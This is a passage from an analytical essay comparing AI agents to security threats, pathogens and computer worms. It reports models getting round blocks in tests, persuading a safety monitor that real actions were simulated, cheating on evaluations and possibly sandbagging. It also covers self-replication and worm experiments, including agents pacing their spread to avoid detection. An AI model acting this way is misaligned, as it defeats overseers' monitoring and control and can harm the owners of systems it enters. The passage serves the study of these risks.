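One way to tell whether an AI agent behaves like a security problem or a passive hazard is to block one route to failure and see whether the agent finds another. A passive hazard, such as a worn bolt, doesn't adapt to the block. In Anthropic's limited experiments, Mythos 5 often tried to get around a block, though only with fairly simple changes, while Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target. Kouremetis found that stricter warnings shifted some of the remaining cheating from one forbidden method to another, as expected of a security problem.

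But unlike human attackers, today's agents have no settled intention to do harm. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 session and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately 90 percent of the time, whereas a human attacker would have ignored the reminder. If the model had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped only 40 percent of the time. The agent seems to have some of an attacker's persistence, but its aims are those of an overeager employee.

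How much that persistence matters probably depends on the task. An agent with an easy, permitted way to finish has little reason to look for another. Several of Anthropic's test scenarios had no permitted solution, and ordinary safety testing may be least informative for such tasks. Developers therefore need security methods most when an agent has a difficult goal, broad access and a long time to work.

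### Misconfiguration or misbehaviour

On one reading of the incidents, engineers already know what went wrong. *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar) treats them as containment failures and argues that 30-year-old security practices still decide the outcome. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the real issues. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

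Anthropic found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning, but it found a likely contributor that it could correct. While training Mythos 5, it had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The company suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and its staff preferred the version trained without them. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

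The other reading is that the hazard's own actions now help determine the outcome. A misconfigured network explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there, and it doesn't explain the AISI case at all, because the institute had opened the connection on purpose. The best evidence for this reading comes from a monitoring system that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 session. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it was shown the model's written reasoning, and about 50 percent when it wasn't. The model's explanation that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor too, which a passive hazard such as a crack in a bridge could not do to an inspector.

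These readings are compatible as explanations of what has already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. The readings differ over whether the same fixes will be enough for more capable models.

A review by METR gives reasons to doubt that safety methods for passive hazards work on systems that act. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect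 a higher risk. They had seen only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review but did not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize they are being evaluated more often than the company believes.

Limited ability is a good safety argument for a small research reactor, whose power will not grow, but for AI the argument may not hold for the next model. It also depends on measuring ability correctly, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. Cheating makes a model look more able than it is. In Kouremetis's basic condition, models passed 41.5 percent of exercises but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. A model that deliberately did badly would look less able than it is, which is more dangerous because the developer would think it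 needed fewer safeguards.

### Methods that do not depend on good behaviour

Some safety methods work even if a system acts differently in tests than in real use. An agent without a network connection cannot reach outside systems, whether it treats them as real or fake. Limited permissions and a stop switch outside the model also work in both cases, as long as the agent cannot reach them. Engineers still have to test these barriers against a capable agent that is trying to get past them, because random faults are too easy a test.

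Monitoring also still works on systems that act, but it is safer to judge an agent by its actions than by its explanations, which remain useful as leads. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed another of the incidents if the model had not described the harm it was doing. A company could run one monitor that has access to the model's reasoning and another that does not, and investigate when either raises an alarm.

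Accident investigation still works on systems that act, but for a different reason. It starts from what a system did in the real world. Vaid's results suggest one change to the airline model: keeping descriptions of successful cheats out of the shared records that working agents read.

Counting clean trials loses the most value when applied to systems that act. It still sets a useful upper limit on the rate of failures that don't depend on whether a model recognises a test, such as simple arithmetic mistakes. For deliberate rule-breaking, a clean record shows only that the model behaves well in situations it perceives as similar to the tests. A safety case that relies on such a record needs separate evidence that the model could not tell tests from real use, or that the barriers would hold if it misbehaved.

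Developers can also measure real use, as the researchers who caught Volkswagen did. Checking a random sample of an agent's actual work removes the difference between test conditions and real use, and the rule of three applies again if the checkers would recognise a failure and the agent cannot tell which work they will check. However, this method finds failures only after they have happened. A diesel car that fails a roadside measurement has added only a little pollution, but an agent with access to a hospital's records or a bank's payments could do serious harm the first time it fails.

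## Would autonomous AI spread like a pathogen or a computer worm?

AI's autonomy weakens many comparisons with past technologies, but it could strengthen the comparison with pathogens and computer worms. Measles spreads without anyone choosing who catches it next. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, spreads without further decisions from the person who released it. An AI agent that could set up working copies of itself on other machines could also spread without human direction, and the mathematical models used for measles outbreaks might then apply to it.

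### The reproduction number

The simplest epidemic models depend on the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections that each infection produces when nobody is immune:

R = new infections per day × days infectious.

An outbreak grows only if R, the average number of people each patient infects, is above one. Suppose each patient infects one other person every two days and stays infectious for six days. Then R = 0.5 × 6 = 3, so one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27, and the tenth generation has 59,049 cases. If R were 0.9, 1,000 cases would lead to 900, then 810, and the outbreak would die out.

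Immunity slows an outbreak because some contacts can no longer catch the disease. If a share v of the population is immune, each case infects only R × (1 − v) others, and the outbreak shrinks once

v > 1 − 1/R.

For R = 3 the threshold is two-thirds, so health officials can stop the disease without protecting everyone. They can also isolate patients sooner. If isolation cut the time patients could infect others from six days to less than two, R would fall below one without a vaccine.

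In this example, each patient infects one more person every two days on average, and one-sixth of patients recover each day, so the number of patients doubles about every two days. Officials who start responding ten days later face about 28 times as many patients.

### Code Red and Slammer

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM published epidemic models of computer viruses in 1991, when viruses spread mostly on floppy disks. They then studied incidents in a large group of PCs. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), they found that few known viruses had caused real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. Even the successful ones spread more slowly than exponentially. Kephart and White attributed this to people exchanging software mainly within small circles, where a virus soon ran out of new machines. In *Computers and epidemiology* (1993),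 Kephart, White and Chess also found that central reporting and response within an organisation worked very well.

Worms on the internet fitted the simple model better because they could reach any address. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, measured a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Its spread followed an S-curve, in which

new infections per minute = r × I × (1 − I/N).

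Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number the worm can infect, and r is the early growth rate. Growth slows as more infection attempts reach machines that already have the worm.

The number of machines infected by Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes early on, which makes r about 0.019 per minute. Starting from one machine, the equation predicts that the worm would infect 90 percent of 359,000 machines in about 13 hours, in line with what happened. It also predicts a peak of about 1,700 new infections a minute. CAIDA (2001), a research centre that measures internet traffic, counted more than 2,000.

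Slammer was far faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that it doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute on 25 January 2003. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, and at least 75,000 in all. A short calculation comes close to the measured speed. Each infected machine tried about 4,000 random addresses a second, and at least 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses led to a vulnerable machine. Each copy therefore infected about

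4,000 × 75,000 / 4,300,000,000 ≈ 0.07

new machines a second, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. After a few minutes the equation stopped fitting, because Slammer's own traffic had choked the networks it needed.

Many administrators blocked the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, but it had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded that only automatic defences could respond in time.

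Immunizing enough machines to stop Slammer would also have been hard. At 0.07 infections a second, a machine that stayed infected for an hour would have infected about 250 others if enough vulnerable machines had been available. To reach the immunity threshold and keep the worm from spreading, owners would have had to fix more than 99.6 percent of vulnerable machines in advance. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it.

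### What the common fact supports

Comparing AI to a pathogen or a worm makes sense if existing copies keep producing new ones without a person deciding on each. Measles and the computer worms Code Red and Slammer spread this way. If an AI system did too, and copying succeeded at a fairly steady rate, its early growth would be exponential. It would die out if each copy produced fewer than one new copy on average, and removing a few copies early would do more good than removing the same number later.

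Uniform populations would also be dangerous. The Slammer worm could exploit the same flaw in every computer it infected because they all ran the same Microsoft database software, much as one fungus can ruin a field of genetically identical plants.

We can't work out the value of R from this fact, because R can depend on a small detail. In the first version of Code Red, every copy worked through the same list of addresses. The second version gave each copy a different list, and CAIDA attributes the huge outbreak to that seemingly minor change.

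The threshold also depends on who is in contact with whom. According to eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani found that a computer virus could spread widely even at very low levels of infection. Alun Lloyd and Robert May reached somewhat different conclusions, and Lloyd pointed out that the physicists' model let a machine catch the same virus again. Owners prevent reinfection if they patch the flaw when they remove the virus, which can restore a threshold that removal alone would not.

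### When each copy has to pay its way

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and ran on whatever computer it reached. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about four billion times as much space. Sending a file that large costs little, but in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Getting the chips that each copy needs is still the larger obstacle.

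An AI system that rented its chips would have to earn money, so its growth would follow its income. The following figures are only an illustration. Suppose one copy needs eight chips at $2 an hour each, or $384 a day, and starting another copy takes $2,880 in advance. Then

R = days in operation × (daily earnings − 384) / 2,880.

| Earnings per day | Days to fund another copy | R if copies last 90 days | R if copies last 30 days |
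|---|---|---|---|
| $576 | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| $480 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| $432 | 60 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| $384 | never | 0 | 0 |

A copy that earns $480 a day and lasts 90 days has the same R as the disease in the earlier example, but each new copy takes a month to produce, compared with two days for each new infection. Its R is also much easier to reduce, since a 10 percent fall in earnings halves it and a 20 percent fall brings it to zero. Earnings would probably fall as the number of copies grew, because they would all be selling the same skills. Banks and cloud companies could lower R further by closing accounts, without having to find every copy.

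An agent that stole computing power would not have to pay for it. Its growth would depend on how many suitable machines it could break into and how long their owners took to notice. Specialised chips are expensive and usually busy, so their owners have good reason to investigate if they slow down. Cheap household devices get less attention, but they are poorly suited to running a model.

### RepliBench and METR's early analysis

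*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 technical report, defines an agent as self-replicating only if it installs a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the agent's weights, its code and the software they run on.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR (2024) thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of self-replicating AI agents. Even so, it put a lower priority on setting a specific test threshold for replication than on measuring general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

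In 2025 UK AISI's *RepliBench* split autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the machines. It tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, but on only nine when given the hardest versions. The models were good at renting computers, but they never passed an identity check of the kind banks use and had trouble setting up copies that would keep running.

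Success at least once in ten attempts is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds on 7 percent of attempts has about an even chance of meeting it. Replication also requires many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole process only 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the process 82 percent of the time, so a modest improvement on each step can make full replication go from rare to routine. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better in both cases.

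As late as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the abilities needed for loss of control as rudimentary in laboratory tests and concluded that current systems could not combine them in the real world.

### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from the research group Palisade, described the first experiment in which agents broke into a machine, installed a working model there, and had the new copy repeat the process on another target. The machines contained security flaws planted for the experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of its attempts, but it had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than a copy of itself. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 33 percent of attempts.

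A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm directed by an open-weight model. The researchers released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. After seven days without human help, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 61.8 percent of the network, and its longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. The model ran on machines the worm had taken over, so the worm supplied its own computing power. It spread from one machine to about 20 in a week, doubling every 1.6 days on average, roughly 60 times slower than Code Red.

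Guan and colleagues' worm needed at least some machines with a capable graphics chip. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines whether small models could spread among cheap household devices instead. In simplified tests, models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

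The hardware results are less alarming. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a task of 100,000 tokens takes three days. A million boxes grouped this way would together produce about 26,000 tokens a second, as much as 520 agents working at an ordinary 50 tokens a second. An outbreak of that size would therefore produce only about as many tokens as one modest cluster, though it could still do the damage that ordinary malware does.

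The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the main objections. The simulated devices could be entered without a login, so Zhou and Freeman themselves call their success rate an upper bound. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, said that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread, and he denied that the experiment showed self-replication.

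Kurtzer is right about the strict definition, because the directing model never moved. His point about instructions matters less, because a person also has to release an ordinary worm, and one instruction is enough if each copy passes it on. The missing login and the separate server are more serious problems, because in a real outbreak the machines would require a login and the worm would have no separate server to run on. Guan and colleagues' experiment partly answers both objections, because its worm had to break into each machine and did its reasoning on captured hardware.

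*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, still rated the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting, but it based that rating on two 2025 studies, including RepliBench. Its warning about the gap between doing the separate tasks and replicating under realistic conditions remains sound, although the 2026 experiments have closed part of that gap on networks that researchers had set up for them.

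These experiments provide better evidence about how often copying succeeds than about how long a copy lasts once people start removing it, and R depends on both. The best evidence on survival is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust against people trying to shut them down. If copies last only hours, R can stay below one even when most attempts at copying succeed.

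### A spread rate that can change

Simple epidemic models treat the rate of spread as fixed. In practice it changes as viruses mutate and frightened people stay at home, so epidemiologists keep re-estimating R during an outbreak. Unlike a virus, which cannot anticipate a vaccination campaign, an AI system that plans could anticipate countermeasures, and it might change its behaviour before defenders had measured its spread.

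An AI might adapt by spreading more slowly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped control, predicts that a more capable agent may learn to pace its activity to avoid notice. Suppose a fast program makes one copy every two days and administrators remove each copy after six days, so each copy makes three more (R = 3). A cautious version makes one copy every ten days, but each copy survives for 60 days and makes six more (R = 6). Because the cautious version doubles only about every eight days, defenders watching the growth curve would think it less dangerous, but they would have to protect five-sixths of all machines to stop it, compared with two-thirds for the fast one.

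A program can wait without planning. Code Red stopped spreading after 19 July because its author had written the date into it, and it started again on 1 August. Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that a more sophisticated worm could have infected 75,000 machines and then gone dormant, leaving many of them impossible to identify. A program that could plan would also be able to choose when to wait based on what the defenders were doing.

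Planning also makes immunity less reliable. A patch against Slammer protected a machine completely because Slammer could use only one flaw. Guan and colleagues' worm worked out a separate approach for each target, and even used three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Suppose a worm can try ten different flaws, and owners have fixed each one on 90 percent of machines, independently. Only

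0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent

of machines are safe from all ten. To protect two-thirds of machines, enough to stop a worm with an R of 3, owners would have to fix each flaw on 96 percent of them. Using varied software therefore gives less protection against an adaptive worm than it gave against Slammer, although keeping machines on separate networks still helps.

Later copies may also perform better than earlier ones. When Zhou and Freeman's small models left notes for their successors, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. *Signals in the Noise* adds that an agent with more computing power becomes more capable, which could help it obtain even more. Either process would raise R during an outbreak, whereas in the simple epidemic model each case infects fewer others as susceptible hosts run out.

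However, an AI system that can copy itself may not try to. A virus in a suitable cell replicates, but a model's behaviour depends on its training and its task. During RepliBench, some models identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue, while others resorted to replication unprompted. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and used self-replicating malware against one another. The copies were in conflict over a shared task rather than replicating to survive, but developers still cannot assume that replication will happen only when someone asks for it.

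The need for hardware limits how long an AI can stay inactive, as well as how much it can spread. In the rental example, a copy that stopped working to avoid attention would still owe $384 a day and would soon run out of money. But a file of weights on a forgotten disk costs almost nothing to keep, and a single surviving agent that found it and had enough chips could start the spread again.

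## Do comparisons that hold today expire as autonomy grows?

The comparison between AI and computer worms will become stronger if AI systems learn to set up lasting copies of themselves. Greater autonomy would weaken several other comparisons, including some that hold today.

### How a sound inference expires

A comparison between a past technology and AI depends on a fact that is true of both. The past technology's history is over, but AI is still changing, and the comparison expires if the fact stops being true of AI. It then no longer supports the conclusion, even though it did before. The Reynolds analogy expires in the same way when an engineer slows a gas until its eddies die out. An expired comparison was once sound, unlike the old inference that heat is conserved, which never had a true fact behind it.

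Between 1840 and 1900, while railways spread across the United States, the number of horses and mules there grew about sixfold, to more than 21 million. Trains carried goods between stations, but horses had to haul them the rest of the way, so a new line created work for horses. Someone in 1900 could have inferred from sixty years of evidence that better engines were good for horses, but that was true only while some jobs still required horses. Lorries and tractors then took over those jobs, and by 1960 about 3 million animals remained. Unlike horses, people can vote and own businesses, so this decline is not a forecast for human workers.

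We can't tell whether a comparison will expire from how long it has held. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will always spread slowly, and another thinks it will spread slowly until agents can reorganise firms by themselves. Both expect the same slow diffusion until that point, so even fifty slow years would not favour one forecaster over the other, though evidence about what agents can do might.

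### What the two camps agree on

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project about most of AI's long-term future, but the two camps largely agree about when the comparison with electricity would stop holding. In July 2025, members of both spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They explained why that November in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

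They defined strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept that AI is a normal technology before that point. When AI automates one task, the people who did it can probably switch to another, and research speeds up only moderately because other bottlenecks remain. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

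The second point follows almost directly from the definition of strong AGI. People keep their jobs by moving to tasks that machines do badly, and strong AGI would be better than people at moving to new tasks. The agreement is still useful because it shows that the comparison with electricity holds only if some necessary work remains that only people can do.

The camps still disagree about whether strong AGI could be developed in a laboratory. Kapoor and Narayanan regard any form of AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. They think building it would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of development. For example, an AI that ran a simulated hospital perfectly would still have to learn from real ones. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

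The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so nothing about driving means AI must take decades to learn it. If AI learned as much from each example as people do, the feedback loop would be much shorter. The project's three contributors to the joint paper expected AI companies to reach strong AGI by automating their own research. At the time, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

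### Narayanan's condition

In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that his normal technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI.

By September AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and some people took this as a sign that the discontinuity was near. Narayanan disagreed. He distinguished several developments that people treat as one, though any of them could happen without the next: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

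His main precedent is programming. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they ship software only moderately faster. He therefore expects no sudden change even if AI does every research task that someone can specify, because people will still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. The precedent is reasonable evidence about today's models but weaker evidence about later ones, which might learn to do the work between tasks too.

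Narayanan makes an exception for what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a closed loop in which AI builds better AI without people. He thinks it could end human control and that regulators should focus on it rather than on computing power. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. At present it is a whole company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

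### The expectations a year later

The two camps thought that AI before strong AGI would be mostly a tool, unable to work autonomously for long periods. That description was specific enough to check.

METR measures something close to this with its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she had guessed 24. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, by November leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

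These doublings vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. For 1 September, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, as Naam discusses.

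Agents can do much more on their own if their users accept more failures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But they failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

Without help, AI can now do well-defined software tasks that would take a person days, so the two camps were wrong about those tasks. They were closer to right about ordinary work, where agents still fail too often for people to leave them unsupervised.

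They also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that more AI proofs followed, some from Google.

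Alpöge's involvement makes it debatable whether the Riemann proof was an independent discovery. Even so, the expectation already looks too cautious for mathematics, with more than two years to go. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check every step of a proof. Most sciences need experiments, and the proofs are little evidence of how well AI would choose and interpret them.

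Most of the other expectations still stand. Both camps thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress has been fast enough to make it increasingly difficult to measure. Both camps also thought that AI might still fail at simple errands in 2029, such as booking a flight, and that people would still do most jobs in early 2029. Two results so far are consistent with these expectations. No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees in its tests, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not find any of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

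AI became able to carry out long tasks autonomously and make mathematical discoveries earlier than either camp expected. Yet people still do most of the work, so these abilities are evidently not enough by themselves to make the comparison with electricity out of date.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Both camps had also said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but one has now largely abandoned that expectation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is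 close to the joint paper's definition of strong AGI.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. The figure makes sense if the causes multiply, since

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

This was a large surprise to the forecasters. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

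Their forecasts had already moved in both directions. Their median dates in the joint paper were two to four years later than when they published *AI 2027*. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lifland and colleagues tried several forecasting methods in November. Simple extrapolations gave dates from about July 2027 to mid-2028, and their own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Several of the methods use that estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. The forecast is a good reason to prepare for an early date, but it would be much stronger if outsiders could examine the data behind it.

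### Sudden or gradual

Narayanan's condition refers to a discontinuity, but the AI Futures Project does not expect one. It compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. In the joint paper, its contributors added that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if AI took a long time to go from doing most jobs to nearly all of them.

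Under the bottleneck formula, a gradual change can have a sudden effect, for example if AI takes over another tenth of research work each year and does that part instantly.

| Years | Share of work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times |
| 9 | 90% | 10 times |
| 10 | 100% | limited only by chips and experiments |

AI's share of the work rises steadily, but research speed only doubles in the first five years and then rises fivefold in the next four. Someone who had measured the first five years would have had little reason to expect that acceleration. If Narayanan is right that people will always keep part of the work, research speed levels off instead, at a level that depends on how large that part is.

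A comparison can also expire earlier in an AI laboratory than in a hospital. It can hold again later if a firm takes away its agents' passwords, because the agents then depend on people again.

### A sign for each fact

The comparisons will not all expire at once, because they rest on different facts, and only some of those facts require the technology to be passive. Each fact needs its own sign that it no longer holds. The numbers below are one reasonable choice among several.

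| Fact | Sign that it has failed | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complements set the pace | Most established firms that adopt a new agent reorganise around it within three months, with little human work | Not seen |
| Copying is cheap | Published or stolen weights no longer run on other people's chips | Not seen |
| Inputs are scarce | A group matches the best current model using fewer than 1,000 chips for 100 days | Not seen, but getting easier |
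| Researchers can restrain themselves | Agents continue a project after its developers have ordered a halt, or behave worse after a restart than in the tests that justified it | Partly seen |
| Safeguards fail independently | An agent gets past two safeguards that its developer had treated as separate | Seen |

The comparison with electricity may last longest in heavily regulated work. For AI research, randomised trials could give an earlier sign than a survey of firms that the comparison no longer holds. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster with help from one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear score. If later trials showed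 the time people needed falling towards zero on open-ended tasks as well, people would no longer be setting the pace of research.

AI models could stop being easy to copy if developers encrypted their weights, but growing autonomy is no reason to expect that. The limits that scarce chips place on AI would loosen faster if AI systems discovered better algorithms.

The evidence is mixed on whether comparisons with past technologies about restraint will still hold as AI becomes more autonomous. OpenAI's September pause held once the company had ordered it, but models can recognise tests, which makes it harder to know when to resume.

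Safeguards have already failed to work independently in some systems, such as OpenAI's test environment in July. Developers can repair these systems, so comparisons that rely on independent safeguards need not expire permanently, but developers can no longer assume independence without testing it.

If AI copies multiplied on ordinary computers for several weeks while the owners tried to remove them, that would be convincing evidence that the worm comparison now holds. The experiments of 2026 do not meet this standard because they took place on networks that researchers had set up.

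### Can expiry excuse any forecast?

A forecaster who compares AI to electricity but allows that the comparison may expire may never have to admit a mistake. The forecaster can cite slow adoption as evidence for the comparison, and if AI spreads quickly, can say that the comparison has expired but was right until then. People who expect rapid change have a similar excuse, because after each year without it they can say it is still to come.

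Narayanan and Kapoor are somewhat vulnerable to this objection. They acknowledge that their thesis seems almost tautological to many readers, and they regard it as a very weak claim. They also see AGI as partly a property of the environment, which makes the thesis harder to test. If a system counted as AGI only once it worked well throughout the economy, AGI could not arrive before AI had spread, and no laboratory result could be evidence against slow diffusion.

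Forecasters can avoid this by naming beforehand signs that people can observe without first deciding whether the forecast came true, such as "firms reorganise within three months" rather than "AI stops being normal". A forecast also needs a date or a probability, since otherwise its defenders can always answer "not yet".

Both camps have met this standard at times. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan's prediction that there will be no sudden jump when AI does all specifiable tasks could also be proved wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario's numbers in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they had forecast, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

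Probabilities stated in advance also show how far to change one's mind. Under the AI Futures Project's model, the November speed-up had at most a 4 percent chance. Suppose a rival model had put the chance at 40 percent, and someone had considered the two models equally credible. If METR's estimate is right, that person should now consider the rival at least ten times as credible.

Naming a sign does not help much if nobody can tell whether it has appeared. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the risks of AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Nearly four months after mid-July, METR still could not say for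 certain whether they had, even though it had seen extensive private data.
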